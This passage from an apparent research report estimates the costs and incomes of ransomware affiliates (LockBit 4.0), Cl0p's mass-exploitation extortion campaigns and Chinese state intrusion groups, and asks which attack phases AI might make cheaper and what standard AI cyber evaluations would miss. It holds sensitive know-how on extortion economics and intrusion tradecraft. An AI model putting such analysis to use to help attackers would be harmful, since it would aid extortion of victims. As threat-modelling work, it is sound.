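$$\frac{0.8 \times 3.7 \times 92{,}000}{117} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ dollars}$$

Vojtáš converts at the price on 26 June 2025. Using that price here would raise both results by about 17%, while dividing by 156 victims instead of 118 would lower them by about a quarter. Including or excluding the Swiss payment changes the results much more than either of these choices.

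Even the smaller sum went mostly to one person. TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* estimates that an affiliate calling himself Christopher earned $196,240. Trellix attributes to him eight payments from 14 victims, many of them in Taiwan. He usually asked for between $25,000 and $120,000 and gave large discounts. Excluding the Swiss payment, the other affiliates together earned roughly $76,000 in more than four months.

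An income of $2,300 is less than a month's pay for the Russian expert in Murray and colleagues' calculation, and far less than the $20,000 per victim in the worked example. Either these affiliates did much less work than the example assumes, or most of them lost money while hoping for a victim like the Swiss IT provider, and the leak doesn't show which.

### LockBit 4.0 compared with the wider market

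LockBit 4.0 had a damaged reputation and accepted almost anyone as an affiliate. Its administrator labelled 62 users of the leaked panel "newbie" and five "verified". After the leak, he called it a lesser panel and claimed that the group's full panel was still running. But Trellix points out that verified affiliates also used the leaked panel and received substantial payouts.

The database is also incomplete. Gray and colleagues found 35 victim entries missing, in clusters that suggest someone deleted them on purpose. It also omits payments in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace, and some negotiations were still going on when the records stopped. The true payment rate may therefore be somewhat higher than any in the table.

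Figures for the wider market also show that most victims now refuse to pay. Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, found that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, and 19% paid where attackers stole data without encrypting anything, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the overall payment rate fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, and the rate for theft alone fell to 15%.

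Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a steeper fall in the payment rate. Its figures are 78.9% for 2022 and 63.8% for 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and 28% for 2025, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. Coveware's data cover only organisations that hired help, which may be one reason the two series differ.

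But victims who pay are paying more. The median payment Chainalysis recorded rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, while total payments fell only 8%, to $820 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Chainalysis suggests that attackers now study stolen data to make more targeted threats. A Chainalysis analyst told The Defiant that a few very large payments probably explain the higher median, but this is less convincing because a few outliers hardly move a median.

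The median payment in Trellix's list for LockBit 4.0 is about $14,000, while Coveware's median for the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000. An affiliate in a more successful group could therefore spend far more on each victim than a LockBit affiliate could, and the leaked incomes are best read as incomes at the bottom of the market.

### The price of access

Access has become very cheap. The Record, citing the cybercrime intelligence firm Darkweb IQ, reports that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and that supply now exceeds demand. Chainalysis attributes the fall partly to AI and the bulk sale of passwords stolen by malware. The training organisation SANS gives an average of about $671 for 2025 and puts "premium" access to large companies in a separate class.

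Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in the same year, equal to 1.7% of what victims paid in ransoms. It expects to attribute more payments to brokers later, but the share would still be small even if it doubled or tripled.

An average price doesn't account for failed attacks, though. If LockBit's affiliates had bought access to all 550 of their targets at $671 each, they would have spent $369,000, more than the $272,000 they earned excluding the Swiss payment. Access is a minor expense for a crew that collects six-figure ransoms, but an affiliate who earned little and bought all of their access could have lost money on that alone. How many affiliates bought access is unknown, because the database field that might have recorded where a login came from is empty.

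Many crews still do this work themselves. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of all incidents. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market splitting into cheap, high-volume attacks on medium-sized firms and costly, targeted intrusions at large ones. The group Silent Ransom, which received several very large payments from law firms in 2026, uses methods that no broker sells for $439. It telephones employees while pretending to be IT support, and has even sent people into offices to pose as technicians.

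### What remains after buying access

If a crew buys access, its main remaining costs should be movement through the network and extortion. In the worked example, replacing the $4,000 cost of getting in with $439 for purchased access cuts the marginal cost per victim from $20,000 to $16,439, with movement and extortion each making up 49%. The leaks weakly support this for movement, but they suggest that extortion takes less labour than the example assumes.

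The LockBit database contains 4,423 chat messages. If each took an affiliate ten minutes, negotiating for the whole panel would have taken 737 hours, about what one person working full time could do in those 132 days. Ten minutes is a generous estimate, since some messages were automatic and victims wrote many of the others.

Preparing to bargain takes more time. Castaño and colleagues found affiliates quoting victims' insurance policies and bank balances to them, so somebody had searched the stolen files. Forescout reports that the attacker of the Swiss provider took four days to assess its finances before demanding $2 million. This work resembles the sorting of collected data in espionage, and the only trace of it in the records is an occasional well-informed demand.

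Extortion is still a bottleneck: 63 of the 81 victims who negotiated after a demand paid nothing. AI that only wrote the messages would save very little. If it found the insurance policy in every set of stolen files, it might raise the share who pay or the amount, and on LockBit's figures doubling either would double the affiliates' income. (Reports of real attackers using AI give some idea of whether this is happening.)

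The leaked records contain almost nothing about how attackers move between machines inside a victim's network. Coveware saw such movement in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and data theft in the same share, but these figures show only that the work is common, not how long it takes. Gray and colleagues infer a shortage of skilled intruders from the gap between the number of malware builds and the number of victims, but repeated builds explain part of that gap. The best argument that this phase is expensive is indirect. Affiliates keep 80% of the ransom, even though access costs a few hundred dollars and the operator supplies the malware, so they probably provide the scarce skill. However, the 80% also compensates them for the risk of arrest and for attacks on victims who never pay, and the records don't show how much of it is for skill.

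The operator's work, which earns 20% of the ransom, may be easier to replace than the affiliate's. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* found that 47 of 85 leak sites had published fewer than ten victims that quarter, and took this as a sign that more affiliates were attacking independently. "Lone Wolf" was Coveware's largest category in the second quarter of 2026, with 17% of cases. An extortionist who works alone keeps the whole ransom but has to supply the malware, if he uses any, and a way to negotiate. If AI supplied both, he would earn a quarter more than an affiliate, as long as victims trusted an unknown name enough to pay.

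## Case reports of mass exploitation: Cl0p and MOVEit

Cl0p (also spelled Clop) obtains a flaw in a product that many large organisations use, copies data from as many of them as it can before the maker issues a fix, and then demands money for not publishing the data. This approach avoids most of the work that LockBit's affiliates had to do for each victim. Cl0p's best-documented campaign is its 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, Progress Software's file-transfer program.

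### The MOVEit campaign

The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that Progress didn't know about it and had no fix. Cl0p seems to have had it for almost two years before the attack. *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes what Kroll found in its clients' server logs afterwards. Somebody had tested the flaw between 6 and 18 July 2021, slowly enough to suggest a person typing commands. On 27 April 2022 the same activity reached two clients in less than 24 seconds, which suggests an automated tool. It returned for about 20 hours on 15 and 16 May 2023, and for under 22 minutes on 22 May. It was apparently meant to collect an ID number that shows which organisation a server belongs to. Kroll's evidence linking the tests to Cl0p is circumstantial, since it rests on the internet addresses they came from. But the firm has high confidence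 that a working attack existed by July 2021.

Most of the theft took place on 27 and 28 May 2023, a holiday weekend in the US. *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Cl0p put a web shell (a small program that gives an outsider control of a web server) on MOVEit servers and used it to copy data from the databases behind them. Cl0p automated the theft with a script. In Kroll's *Webinar Replay*, which draws on more than 50 investigations, the firm's experts recall that the attack was extremely fast and that they found no client who had escaped the theft.

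Progress warned its customers on 30 May and issued a fix the next day. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes a senior CISA official who said that many organisations installed it before Cl0p could attack them. Within a week of the fix, Cl0p posted a notice on its leak site telling MOVEit users to email it and threatening to name those who didn't. It also claimed to have deleted any data from governments, cities and police forces. But six weeks later it listed the British and Irish communications regulators on the site, according to *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* by Emsisoft, a security company that kept a public count of victims.

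By June 2024, Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million affected people, using breach notices, company filings and Cl0p's leak site. Most of these organisations never ran a server that Cl0p attacked. The news site Cybersecurity Dive calculated that 84% of the roughly 2,700 victims known at the start of 2024 had lost their data through a supplier, which implies that Cl0p attacked only about 430 of them directly. It also calculated that about 100 initial break-ins accounted for nearly 2,300 breaches.

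### The phases Cl0p skipped

A MOVEit server holds files that its owner chose to send securely, so Cl0p didn't have to search the rest of the network for valuable data. In the group's previous campaign, against a similar product called GoAnywhere, the FBI and CISA found no sign that it had moved beyond the product itself. The web shell used against MOVEit could create an administrator account that would survive a rebuild of the server, but such persistence matters little to an attacker who finishes in two days. Cl0p also encrypted nothing, which Emsisoft attributes to the group's rush to reach as many organisations as possible before the fix came out.

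The group knew how to do the rest, so this was a choice. The FBI and CISA say it has run a ransomware service, worked as an affiliate for others, and sold and bought access to networks. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* reports that in 2021 the group used a flaw in another file-transfer product, Serv-U, to break into company networks and plant ransomware.

Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) gives a reason to steal data without encrypting it. Extortion by encryption takes more work than any other kind, because skilled people have to find their way through the network and take over its most important machines, and they all want a share of the ransom. Theft alone gives Cl0p less leverage, because the victim can keep working and Cl0p can offer only a promise not to publish the data.

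### Where the cost went

Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes buying a zero-day as the first step in Cl0p's method. It repeats a report that the zero-day used in the group's first such campaign, against an Accellion file-transfer product in 2020 and 2021, sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. That price is hearsay, and no price has been made public for any of the flaws Cl0p used later. For MOVEit, the long period of testing suggests that the group developed or at least refined the attack itself, in which case the main expense was labour. The almost two years between the first test and the theft are a poor measure of that labour, because the tests Kroll found add up to about two weeks.

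The work of preparing a campaign doesn't grow with the number of victims, but Cl0p needs a new flaw and new tools for each campaign. The FBI and CISA list different web shells for the Accellion and MOVEit campaigns, because each shell has to work with the product's own database.

Dealing with the victims also took a lot of work. Cl0p claimed about 130 victims from ten days of attacks on GoAnywhere. The FBI and CISA report that the group then went through the stolen data for several weeks while it sent ransom notes to senior executives, whom it had probably looked up online. Kroll concludes that the MOVEit attack was ready by that time and that Cl0p chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. Waiting was risky, because Progress might have found and fixed the flaw in the meantime. Kroll doesn't explain the delay, but one plausible reason is that the group couldn't handle more victims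 at once. If so, its bottleneck in early 2023 was sorting data and extorting victims, and it already had more flaws than it could use.

Cl0p's MOVEit campaign fits this explanation. Kroll thinks the ID numbers helped Cl0p sort the stolen data by victim, and Cl0p left victims to make the first contact by posting a notice on its leak site. Other criminals who attack in bulk also reduce this work. Coveware describes crews that automatically encrypt storage devices at many companies, set a low fixed price and typically refuse to negotiate, because negotiators cost money.

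### Income per victim

In July 2023 Coveware estimated that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from MOVEit, although only a tiny percentage of victims had even tried to negotiate. In 2026 it put the share who paid at about 2.5%. The income per victim depends on which victims one counts:

| Victims counted | Number | Income per victim |
|---|---|---|
| All known victims (Emsisoft) | 2,773 | $27,000 to $36,000 |
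| Direct victims, as Coveware expected in 2023 | 1,000 | $75,000 to $100,000 |
| Direct victims, from Cybersecurity Dive's percentage | 430 | $175,000 to $230,000 |

Direct victims are the better basis for a comparison with costs, because Cl0p had to attack each of their servers, whereas it got the data of a supplier's customers by attacking the supplier. But even the lowest figure is well above the $15,500 per victim that LockBit 4.0's affiliates could expect.

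The total is uncertain because Coveware forecast it while the extortion was still going on and didn't explain its method. Coveware expected the money to come from a "small handful" of victims, but five victims would have had to pay $15 million to $20 million each, much more than the payments it describes, which were several times the average ransom of about $740,000. Sophos reports the same total as an industry estimate that assumes a 10% success rate. Coveware's later figures fit the total better. If 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 organisations paid, 50 to 75 victims would have had to pay an average of $1 million to $2 million each to reach it. The total is therefore plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

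### Payment rates since 2021

Coveware counts five campaigns of this kind up to the end of 2025. The last one used a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and supply chains. The number of Oracle victims in the table comes from *The long tail of Clop's PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (Kapko, 2026), and the rest comes from Coveware.

| Product | Year | Organisations affected | Share that paid |
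|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2020–21 | More than 100 | Close to 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000, including indirect victims | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Dozens | No figure, but among the lowest |

These percentages come from the cases Coveware handled, and it doesn't say how many there were. The GoAnywhere figure has some independent support. Cl0p claimed about 130 victims in that campaign, and Kroll saw nearly 100 of them on the leak site. Roughly a quarter never appeared there, and many of those may have paid. The Cleo figure is much weaker. Suppose 2% of 300 Cleo victims paid, giving Cl0p six ransoms, and Coveware handled 20 of the cases. Coveware would then have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no payments.

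A falling payment rate doesn't necessarily mean falling income. On these figures, about 25 organisations paid after Accellion and 50 to 75 after MOVEit. Cl0p's income has probably fallen since MOVEit, though, because it never again reached thousands of organisations.

The Oracle campaign is the best evidence that victims have become less willing to pay. Many MOVEit victims could work out what Cl0p had taken, and the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive, so both groups had little reason to pay. Oracle's customers mostly couldn't tell what had been taken, and the data was often sensitive. Coveware considers these close to ideal conditions for extortion, but few victims even replied. It thinks companies have learned that paying does little for them, since they still have to notify regulators, may still face lawsuits, and the thieves may keep the data anyway.

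Palmer (2026), in *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*, reports that a second extortion group, ShinyHunters, used the same flaw in the Oracle thefts. Something similar happened in June 2026 after a theft from Klue, a company that held sales records for many others. Coveware reports that a ransom was supposedly paid, but another criminal group had kept samples of the data and the names of the victims, who then faced further threats.

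### What happened in 2026

Coveware predicted in February 2026 that extortionists might return to encryption because theft alone paid so badly. Cl0p instead ran another theft campaign in June, through a zero-day in PTC's Windchill and FlexPLM, which manufacturers and retailers use to manage products and supply chains. Kapko reports that the break-ins probably began early that month, before PTC disclosed the flaw on 17 June, and that the extortion emails followed in mid-July. By 19 August Cl0p had named more than 40 organisations on its leak site (Kovacs, 2026, *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*), but nobody has published a payment rate for the campaign.

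The PTC tools could do more than data theft requires. The security company ReliaQuest found that they could steal passwords, keep access open, move through a network and encrypt data without anyone typing commands. Kapko doesn't report Cl0p using the last two functions on any victim. But the group has evidently automated the phases it used to skip, and if it starts to use those functions, its operations will look more like ordinary ransomware.

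Cl0p may have carried on because it needs so few victims to pay. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented costs, a mass exploiter spends $800,000 to attack 300 organisations, so a single payment of $1 million would cover the attack. An affiliate who spends $20,000 on each victim would lose money at that payment rate.

Theft alone still pays well when attackers concentrate on a few rich victims. Coveware wrote in February that it rarely led to large settlements, but the firm's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributes a 15% rise in the average ransom in the first quarter, to $680,081, to such attacks on large companies. Silent Ransom's income from law firms then helped push the second-quarter average to $1.88 million. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that the campaigns against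 law firms will affect most of the hundred largest in the US. The attackers plan their phone calls around each partner's profile on the firm's website, attention that Cl0p can't give to hundreds of victims.

On 18 September, ShinyHunters defaced Cl0p's leak site. It claims to have stolen keys, login records and other server data, which it is using to extort Cl0p. If Cl0p's records ever become public, they might show how much Cl0p paid for the vulnerabilities it exploited and how many people it employs to deal with victims. There is currently no evidence on either.

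### What a standard ransomware test would miss

A typical assessment based on ransomware might give an AI model a foothold in a company network and ask it to find the administrators' accounts, move to other machines and encrypt them. Even a model that did all of this for free would have saved Cl0p almost nothing on MOVEit, and a model that failed at all of these tasks could still be very useful to the group.

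An assessor using Cl0p as a model would first test whether an AI can find a serious flaw in a widely used business product and turn it into an attack that works on hundreds of servers without supervision. Controlled tests of AI models have gone furthest on finding the flaw. The assessor would also test whether the AI can work out from a mass of stolen files who owns them, which would do the most damage if published, and how much each owner could afford to pay. A test of hacking skill would leave out this analysis because it doesn't require breaking into anything.

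It is hard to say which of the two would help Cl0p more. If the group did hold back a finished attack in early 2023 because it was busy with other victims, cheaper flaws would have helped it little at the time. Better handling of victims might also raise the payment rate. If an AI system could give 300 victims the attention that Silent Ransom gives a law firm, and this raised the rate to the 15% recently seen when attackers only steal data, Cl0p might collect 45 ransoms, compared with seven or eight at the MOVEit rate. The Oracle campaign is a reason for doubt, because those victims had sensitive data at stake and still refused to pay. Knowing more about a victim also doesn't make the promise to delete the data more believable.

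Six campaigns by one group are a small basis for a separate threat model, but a single campaign can be very large. The security company GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). MOVEit alone affected about as many organisations, including indirect victims, and the main theft took a weekend.

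## Investigations of state intrusions: stealth and years of access

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, kept access to some American networks for at least five years, far longer than Cl0p's operations last. Its financial records aren't public, so the best evidence of where its effort goes comes from investigations of its break-ins. Investigators can often determine which tools the intruders used and when, but not how many people worked on an operation or for how long.

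### What Volt Typhoon did

The main official account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory published in February 2024 by CISA, the FBI and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency). Other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand co-issued it. The advisory draws on US investigations at the victims, which were mainly communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam. Some were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones.

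The group usually followed the same steps. It first researched the organisation's network layout, security measures, user habits and key IT staff. It then broke in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, often using attack code that others had published. Inside, it obtained an administrator's password, used it to reach the server that holds everyone's accounts, and copied the account database, probably to crack more passwords on its own machines. Once it had valid accounts, it did little except look around and test what it could reach. In one case it moved to a system that controls physical equipment and was in a position to move to a second.

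The agencies judged with high confidence that this was pre-positioning for a crisis or a war. They thought neither the targets nor the behaviour fitted ordinary espionage. Industry reports also found that the intruders stole passwords but no other data. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with only medium confidence. Britain's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-UK, and partners from nine other countries still give Volt Typhoon as an example of pre-positioning in *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices*, published in April 2026.

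Mike Horka of Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the US telecoms company Lumen, told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that he saw a combination of pre-positioning and espionage. He said the group had also taken documents about military operations. Somebody has to read stolen documents, which takes more work than testing stolen passwords.

### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once it was inside a network. It worked mostly with the victim's own administration tools and accounts, a method called living off the land. Much security software looks for programs it recognises as malicious, and it may find none when an intruder runs the same tools as the IT department and logs in with a real password. To notice the intruder, a defender has to know what normal activity looks like, such as which administrator works on which machines and at what hours. Volt Typhoon made this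 harder by deleting selected log entries.

With this method, intruders don't have to write malware, check that security products miss it, or replace it once they detect it. Exposure also sets intruders back less, because a tool that comes with Windows still works however often defenders report its misuse, although the intruders can still lose their access.

In return, the intruder has to learn much more about each victim. Volt Typhoon's operators searched login records for particular users and periods, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. According to industry reports cited by CISA, the NSA and the FBI, they also adjusted some commands and repeated them several times, which suggests that people were working them out by hand. Little of what they learn about one water company helps with the next. Learning about victims is therefore a cost per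 victim, whereas malware is mostly a fixed cost.

Stolen passwords also go out of date. In one network the group probably copied the account database from three servers over four years, and in another it did so twice in nine months. Restraint takes little labour, but it slows the operation. A state preparing for a crisis that may be years away can accept the delay more easily than a ransomware crew that wants to be paid soon.

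Mandiant's cases show that criminals also live off the land, and the guidance CISA published alongside the advisory applies to any attacker. Volt Typhoon stands out because it lived off the land for years. An AI model that could learn a network's normal activity from its logs would reduce the work per victim, but only controlled tests can show whether a model can do this unnoticed.

### What five years of access cost

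Keeping access to a network for five years can take far less than five years of work. Zetter reports that Volt Typhoon's hackers often stay inside a network for only a few hours or minutes and then erase their traces. In Kapko (2026), *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, Horka puts the average session at roughly four hours. If we assume one visit a month, five years of access to a victim would take 60 visits and 240 hours, or six weeks' work for one person. This total leaves out the research beforehand, the planning and the reading of login records, but even ten times as much would be a little over a year's work for one person.

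How long an intruder stays undetected also depends on the victim. An intruder who goes unnoticed for five years at a small water company may not be especially skilled, because perhaps nobody was looking. Zetter points out that for years officials had called the group highly sophisticated while giving little evidence for it.

The figure of five years is a minimum for some of the networks, not an average. Investigators can date only the traces that survive, and they can't count the intrusions that nobody found. Horka warns that his team's observations are incomplete. Lumen also notes that most organisations see an operation only when it reaches their own systems, after the preparation is over. Lumen has a commercial interest in this point, since it advertises its ability to see attacks earlier, but the point is sound because a victim's logs can't record an attacker buying a software flaw or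 spending weeks reading about the victim's staff.

### Relay networks as a shared fixed cost

This hidden preparation includes setting up a route to the victim. Attackers can send their traffic through a chain of hijacked devices, mostly home and small-office routers, so that it comes out in the target's region and looks like an ordinary broadband connection. NCSC-UK believes that most China-linked groups now use such relay networks and that several groups may share one. There is evidence that Chinese security companies build and maintain these networks. One company, Integrity Technology Group, managed the Raptor Train network, which infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024.

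When several groups share a network, each pays only a small part of its large fixed cost. Suppose a network costs $2 million a year, an invented figure. If one group built it and used it for only five operations, the network would cost $400,000 per operation. If several groups ran 100 operations through it, it would cost $20,000 per operation. A network can also last for years. Raptor Train ran for more than four years before the US disrupted it, and the KV botnet, which Volt Typhoon used, ran for almost two, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). A sister network of the KV botnet has more than doubled in size since then.

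But the users also share the risk of exposure. *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, 2026) describes a supplier that provides scanning and relays to several groups at once, and argues that shutting down one such supplier would weaken all their campaigns.

Volt Typhoon has moved away from this arrangement. After the US disrupted the KV botnet, the group relied more on a system that Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train. It uses each chain of hijacked devices to enter one target once, then discards the chain. Kapko reports that the group can build a new chain in less than two minutes and has exploited more than 27 classes of device. Each chain must therefore take very little effort to build, but somebody had to find ways into all those kinds of device and has to keep finding new ones as owners install fixes. Horka describes considerable effort devoted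 "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace".

### QTFY, a supplier with its own tools

The supplier that Black Lotus Labs describes is linked to QTFY, the best official example of a state-backed group that builds its own tools. The Justice Department (2026), which seized QTFY's platforms in August, says the group works for a company in Nanjing. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, lists the group's products. They include a scanning and attack platform called QScan, a relay product called QTRouter and at least three systems for managing hijacked devices. QScan held more than 200 ready-made attack programs and processed over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024.

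With tools like these, even reconnaissance becomes a fixed cost. Uren reports that QScan filled a database with nearly a decade of scans, and that QTFY can search it for exposed organisations as soon as a new flaw appears. Its customers include China's Ministry of State Security and its army, so they can share the expense. Research on one company's IT staff, like Volt Typhoon's, is much harder to share.

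In September 2024 QTFY used zero-days in an Ivanti product against three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and others. Four months earlier it had exploited a flaw in a Check Point security product, and it took data from more than 300 organisations. That operation looks a lot like one of Cl0p's campaigns. (The three agencies don't state the group's aims, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Group QTFY Uses Custom-Built Platforms to Target US Infrastructure* considers espionage likely.)

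Even QTFY may not have depended much on secret flaws. In the agencies' timeline of its activity, 12 entries identify a flaw by its official number, and only one of them mentions zero-days. The timeline is a sample, so this proportion is rough.

The timeline also includes failed attempts, which investigations of victims seldom reveal. Eight of its 23 entries describe scans that didn't lead to access, at targets including the US Senate and a children's hospital. An automated scan costs almost nothing, so these failures would have added little to QTFY's costs. A failed attempt by a group that had spent weeks studying its target would cost much more, but no comparable list exists for Volt Typhoon.

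### Salt Typhoon and the telecoms companies

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The main official account is an August 2025 advisory, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which draws on investigations in several countries up to that July. CISA (2025) says the activity it covers overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, so the two may not match exactly. The attackers mainly targeted telecoms companies' large backbone routers.

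They frequently got in through known flaws, according to the summary of the advisory in TechNadu's *CISA Warns of Global Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromising Global Networks* identifies two flaws in Ivanti products that appear both in the advisory and in Tenable's earlier analysis of Salt Typhoon. The weakness of the networks was also known. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was told four years ago that the situation was "perilous".

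Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), reports that the attackers also used trusted connections between providers to reach other networks, and often modified routers to keep their access. These connections reduce the effort needed to reach each additional victim, much as Cl0p reached a supplier's customers by attacking the supplier. Modifying a backbone router probably takes someone who knows telecoms equipment well, even if the attacker never buys an expensive flaw.

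A state may also be able to use infrastructure it has already paid for. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a network belonging to one of three Chinese state-owned companies appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't show that the company helped, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

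T-Mobile detected Salt Typhoon early and largely avoided a widespread breach. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system by hand. Where Salt Typhoon succeeded, the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence services follow people's communications and movements. Intrusion investigators don't see the analysts who do this work, which is easier to trace in budgets and contracts.

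### Do states spend heavily on tools?

The published investigations only partly support the common view that they do.

| Operations | Getting in | Hiding the route | Working inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, in the 2024 advisory | Often published attack code, sometimes zero-days | KV botnet | Mostly the victim's own tools and accounts |
| Volt Typhoon, in the 2026 research | At least four confirmed zero-days and one likely one | A new chain for each entry | Short visits, then clean-up |
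| Salt Typhoon | Often known flaws, plus trusted connections | Little public detail | Modified routers |
| QTFY | More than 200 ready-made attack programs, and zero-days in 2024 | Its own relay product | Remote-control malware in Taiwan's energy sector, otherwise little detail |

Volt Typhoon appears twice because its operations differ so much. It probably entered one victim through a known flaw in an unpatched firewall. But *Silent Train* (Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, 2026) describes zero-day attacks on central management systems, from which an intruder can control many machines and sometimes the networks of the victim's customers. In *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network*, Kovacs (2026) reports that researchers have also linked key-stealing malware to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train. Someone who read only the 2024 advisory would underestimate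 what the group spends on tools.

State groups seem to concentrate their spending on flaws that get them into the network. Recorded Future (2023), a threat intelligence company, found that over 85% of the known zero-days Chinese state groups had used since 2021 were in public-facing products such as firewalls. CISA's *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, from 2021, describes such groups using common open-source or commercial tools and scanning for serious flaws within days of their publication. An attacker who works this way must turn a published flaw into a working attack before the victims install the fix, which takes a different skill from finding an unknown flaw.

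Even expensive flaws may cost little per victim. RAND's example of a browser flaw was worth $500,000. At that price, Volt Typhoon's five flaws would have cost $2.5 million. Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims. If Volt Typhoon had used the flaws on 300 of them, the cost would be about $8,300 per victim, or $50,000 if it had used them on only 50. The true prices are unknown, and a state that finds its own flaws pays salaries rather than a purchase price.

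The "state" category therefore covers at least two cost profiles. In the first, the group spends most of its money on flaws, platforms and other preparation. In the second, it gets in cheaply and spends most of its money studying each victim and keeping its access. The espionage team in the earlier example fits the first profile when it has a single target, spending $1 million on preparation and $500,000 on the target, including $200,000 for work inside the network. A team with borrowed relays and published attack code might spend only $50,000 on preparation and the same $500,000 on the target. If AI halved the cost of preparation, the first team would save 33% of its total and the second less than 5%. If AI halved the cost of working inside the network, the first would save 7% and the second 18%.

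## Budgets, contracts and indictments: what it costs to use stolen data

After copying a foreign ministry's email, an intelligence service has to store it, decrypt any protected files, translate the messages and search them. Someone then has to judge which messages matter and write reports for decision-makers. This work continues as long as the access lasts, because new messages keep arriving. Old data can also become useful again when someone asks a new question. The victim's logs don't record any of this work, but some of it is documented in a leaked US budget, the leaked files of a Chinese hacking company and a US indictment of that company's staff.

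### GENIE: more implants than the staff could use

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the budget. Gellman and Nakashima (2013) reported on it in the Washington Post, in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*. The budget includes a programme called GENIE, in which US specialists break into foreign networks and leave implants, malware that lets them return and copy data.

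| | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Implants available | 21,252 | 2008 |
| Machines with active implants | 68,975 | 2011 |
| Machines of which GENIE made full use | 8,448 | 2011 |
| Staff | 1,870 | Reported with the 2011 figures |
| Implants expected by the end of the year | At least 85,000 | 2013 |
| Budget | $651.7 million | 2013 |

GENIE therefore made full use of 12% of its machines, or about 4.5 per member of staff. The budget works out to $77,000 per machine in full use, or $9,400 per machine with an implant. These figures are rough, because the budget is from two years later and also paid for tools and access that later operations could use.

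Gellman and Nakashima report that GENIE didn't have enough human operators to take remote control of the machines. That shortage doesn't necessarily mean the US had stolen more than it could read, since the analysts who read the results may have worked elsewhere in the NSA. An unused implant isn't necessarily wasted, and one intelligence official compared some of them to a window left unlocked for a later visit. The figures show that GENIE could get into machines faster than its staff could make use of them.

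The NSA responded with automation. Its TURBINE system was meant to manage "potentially millions of implants". The agency's hacking unit was also working on implants that could pick out phone conversations of interest inside a target's network and send back only excerpts. Doing some of the sorting there leaves analysts less to read and produces less outgoing traffic for defenders to notice.

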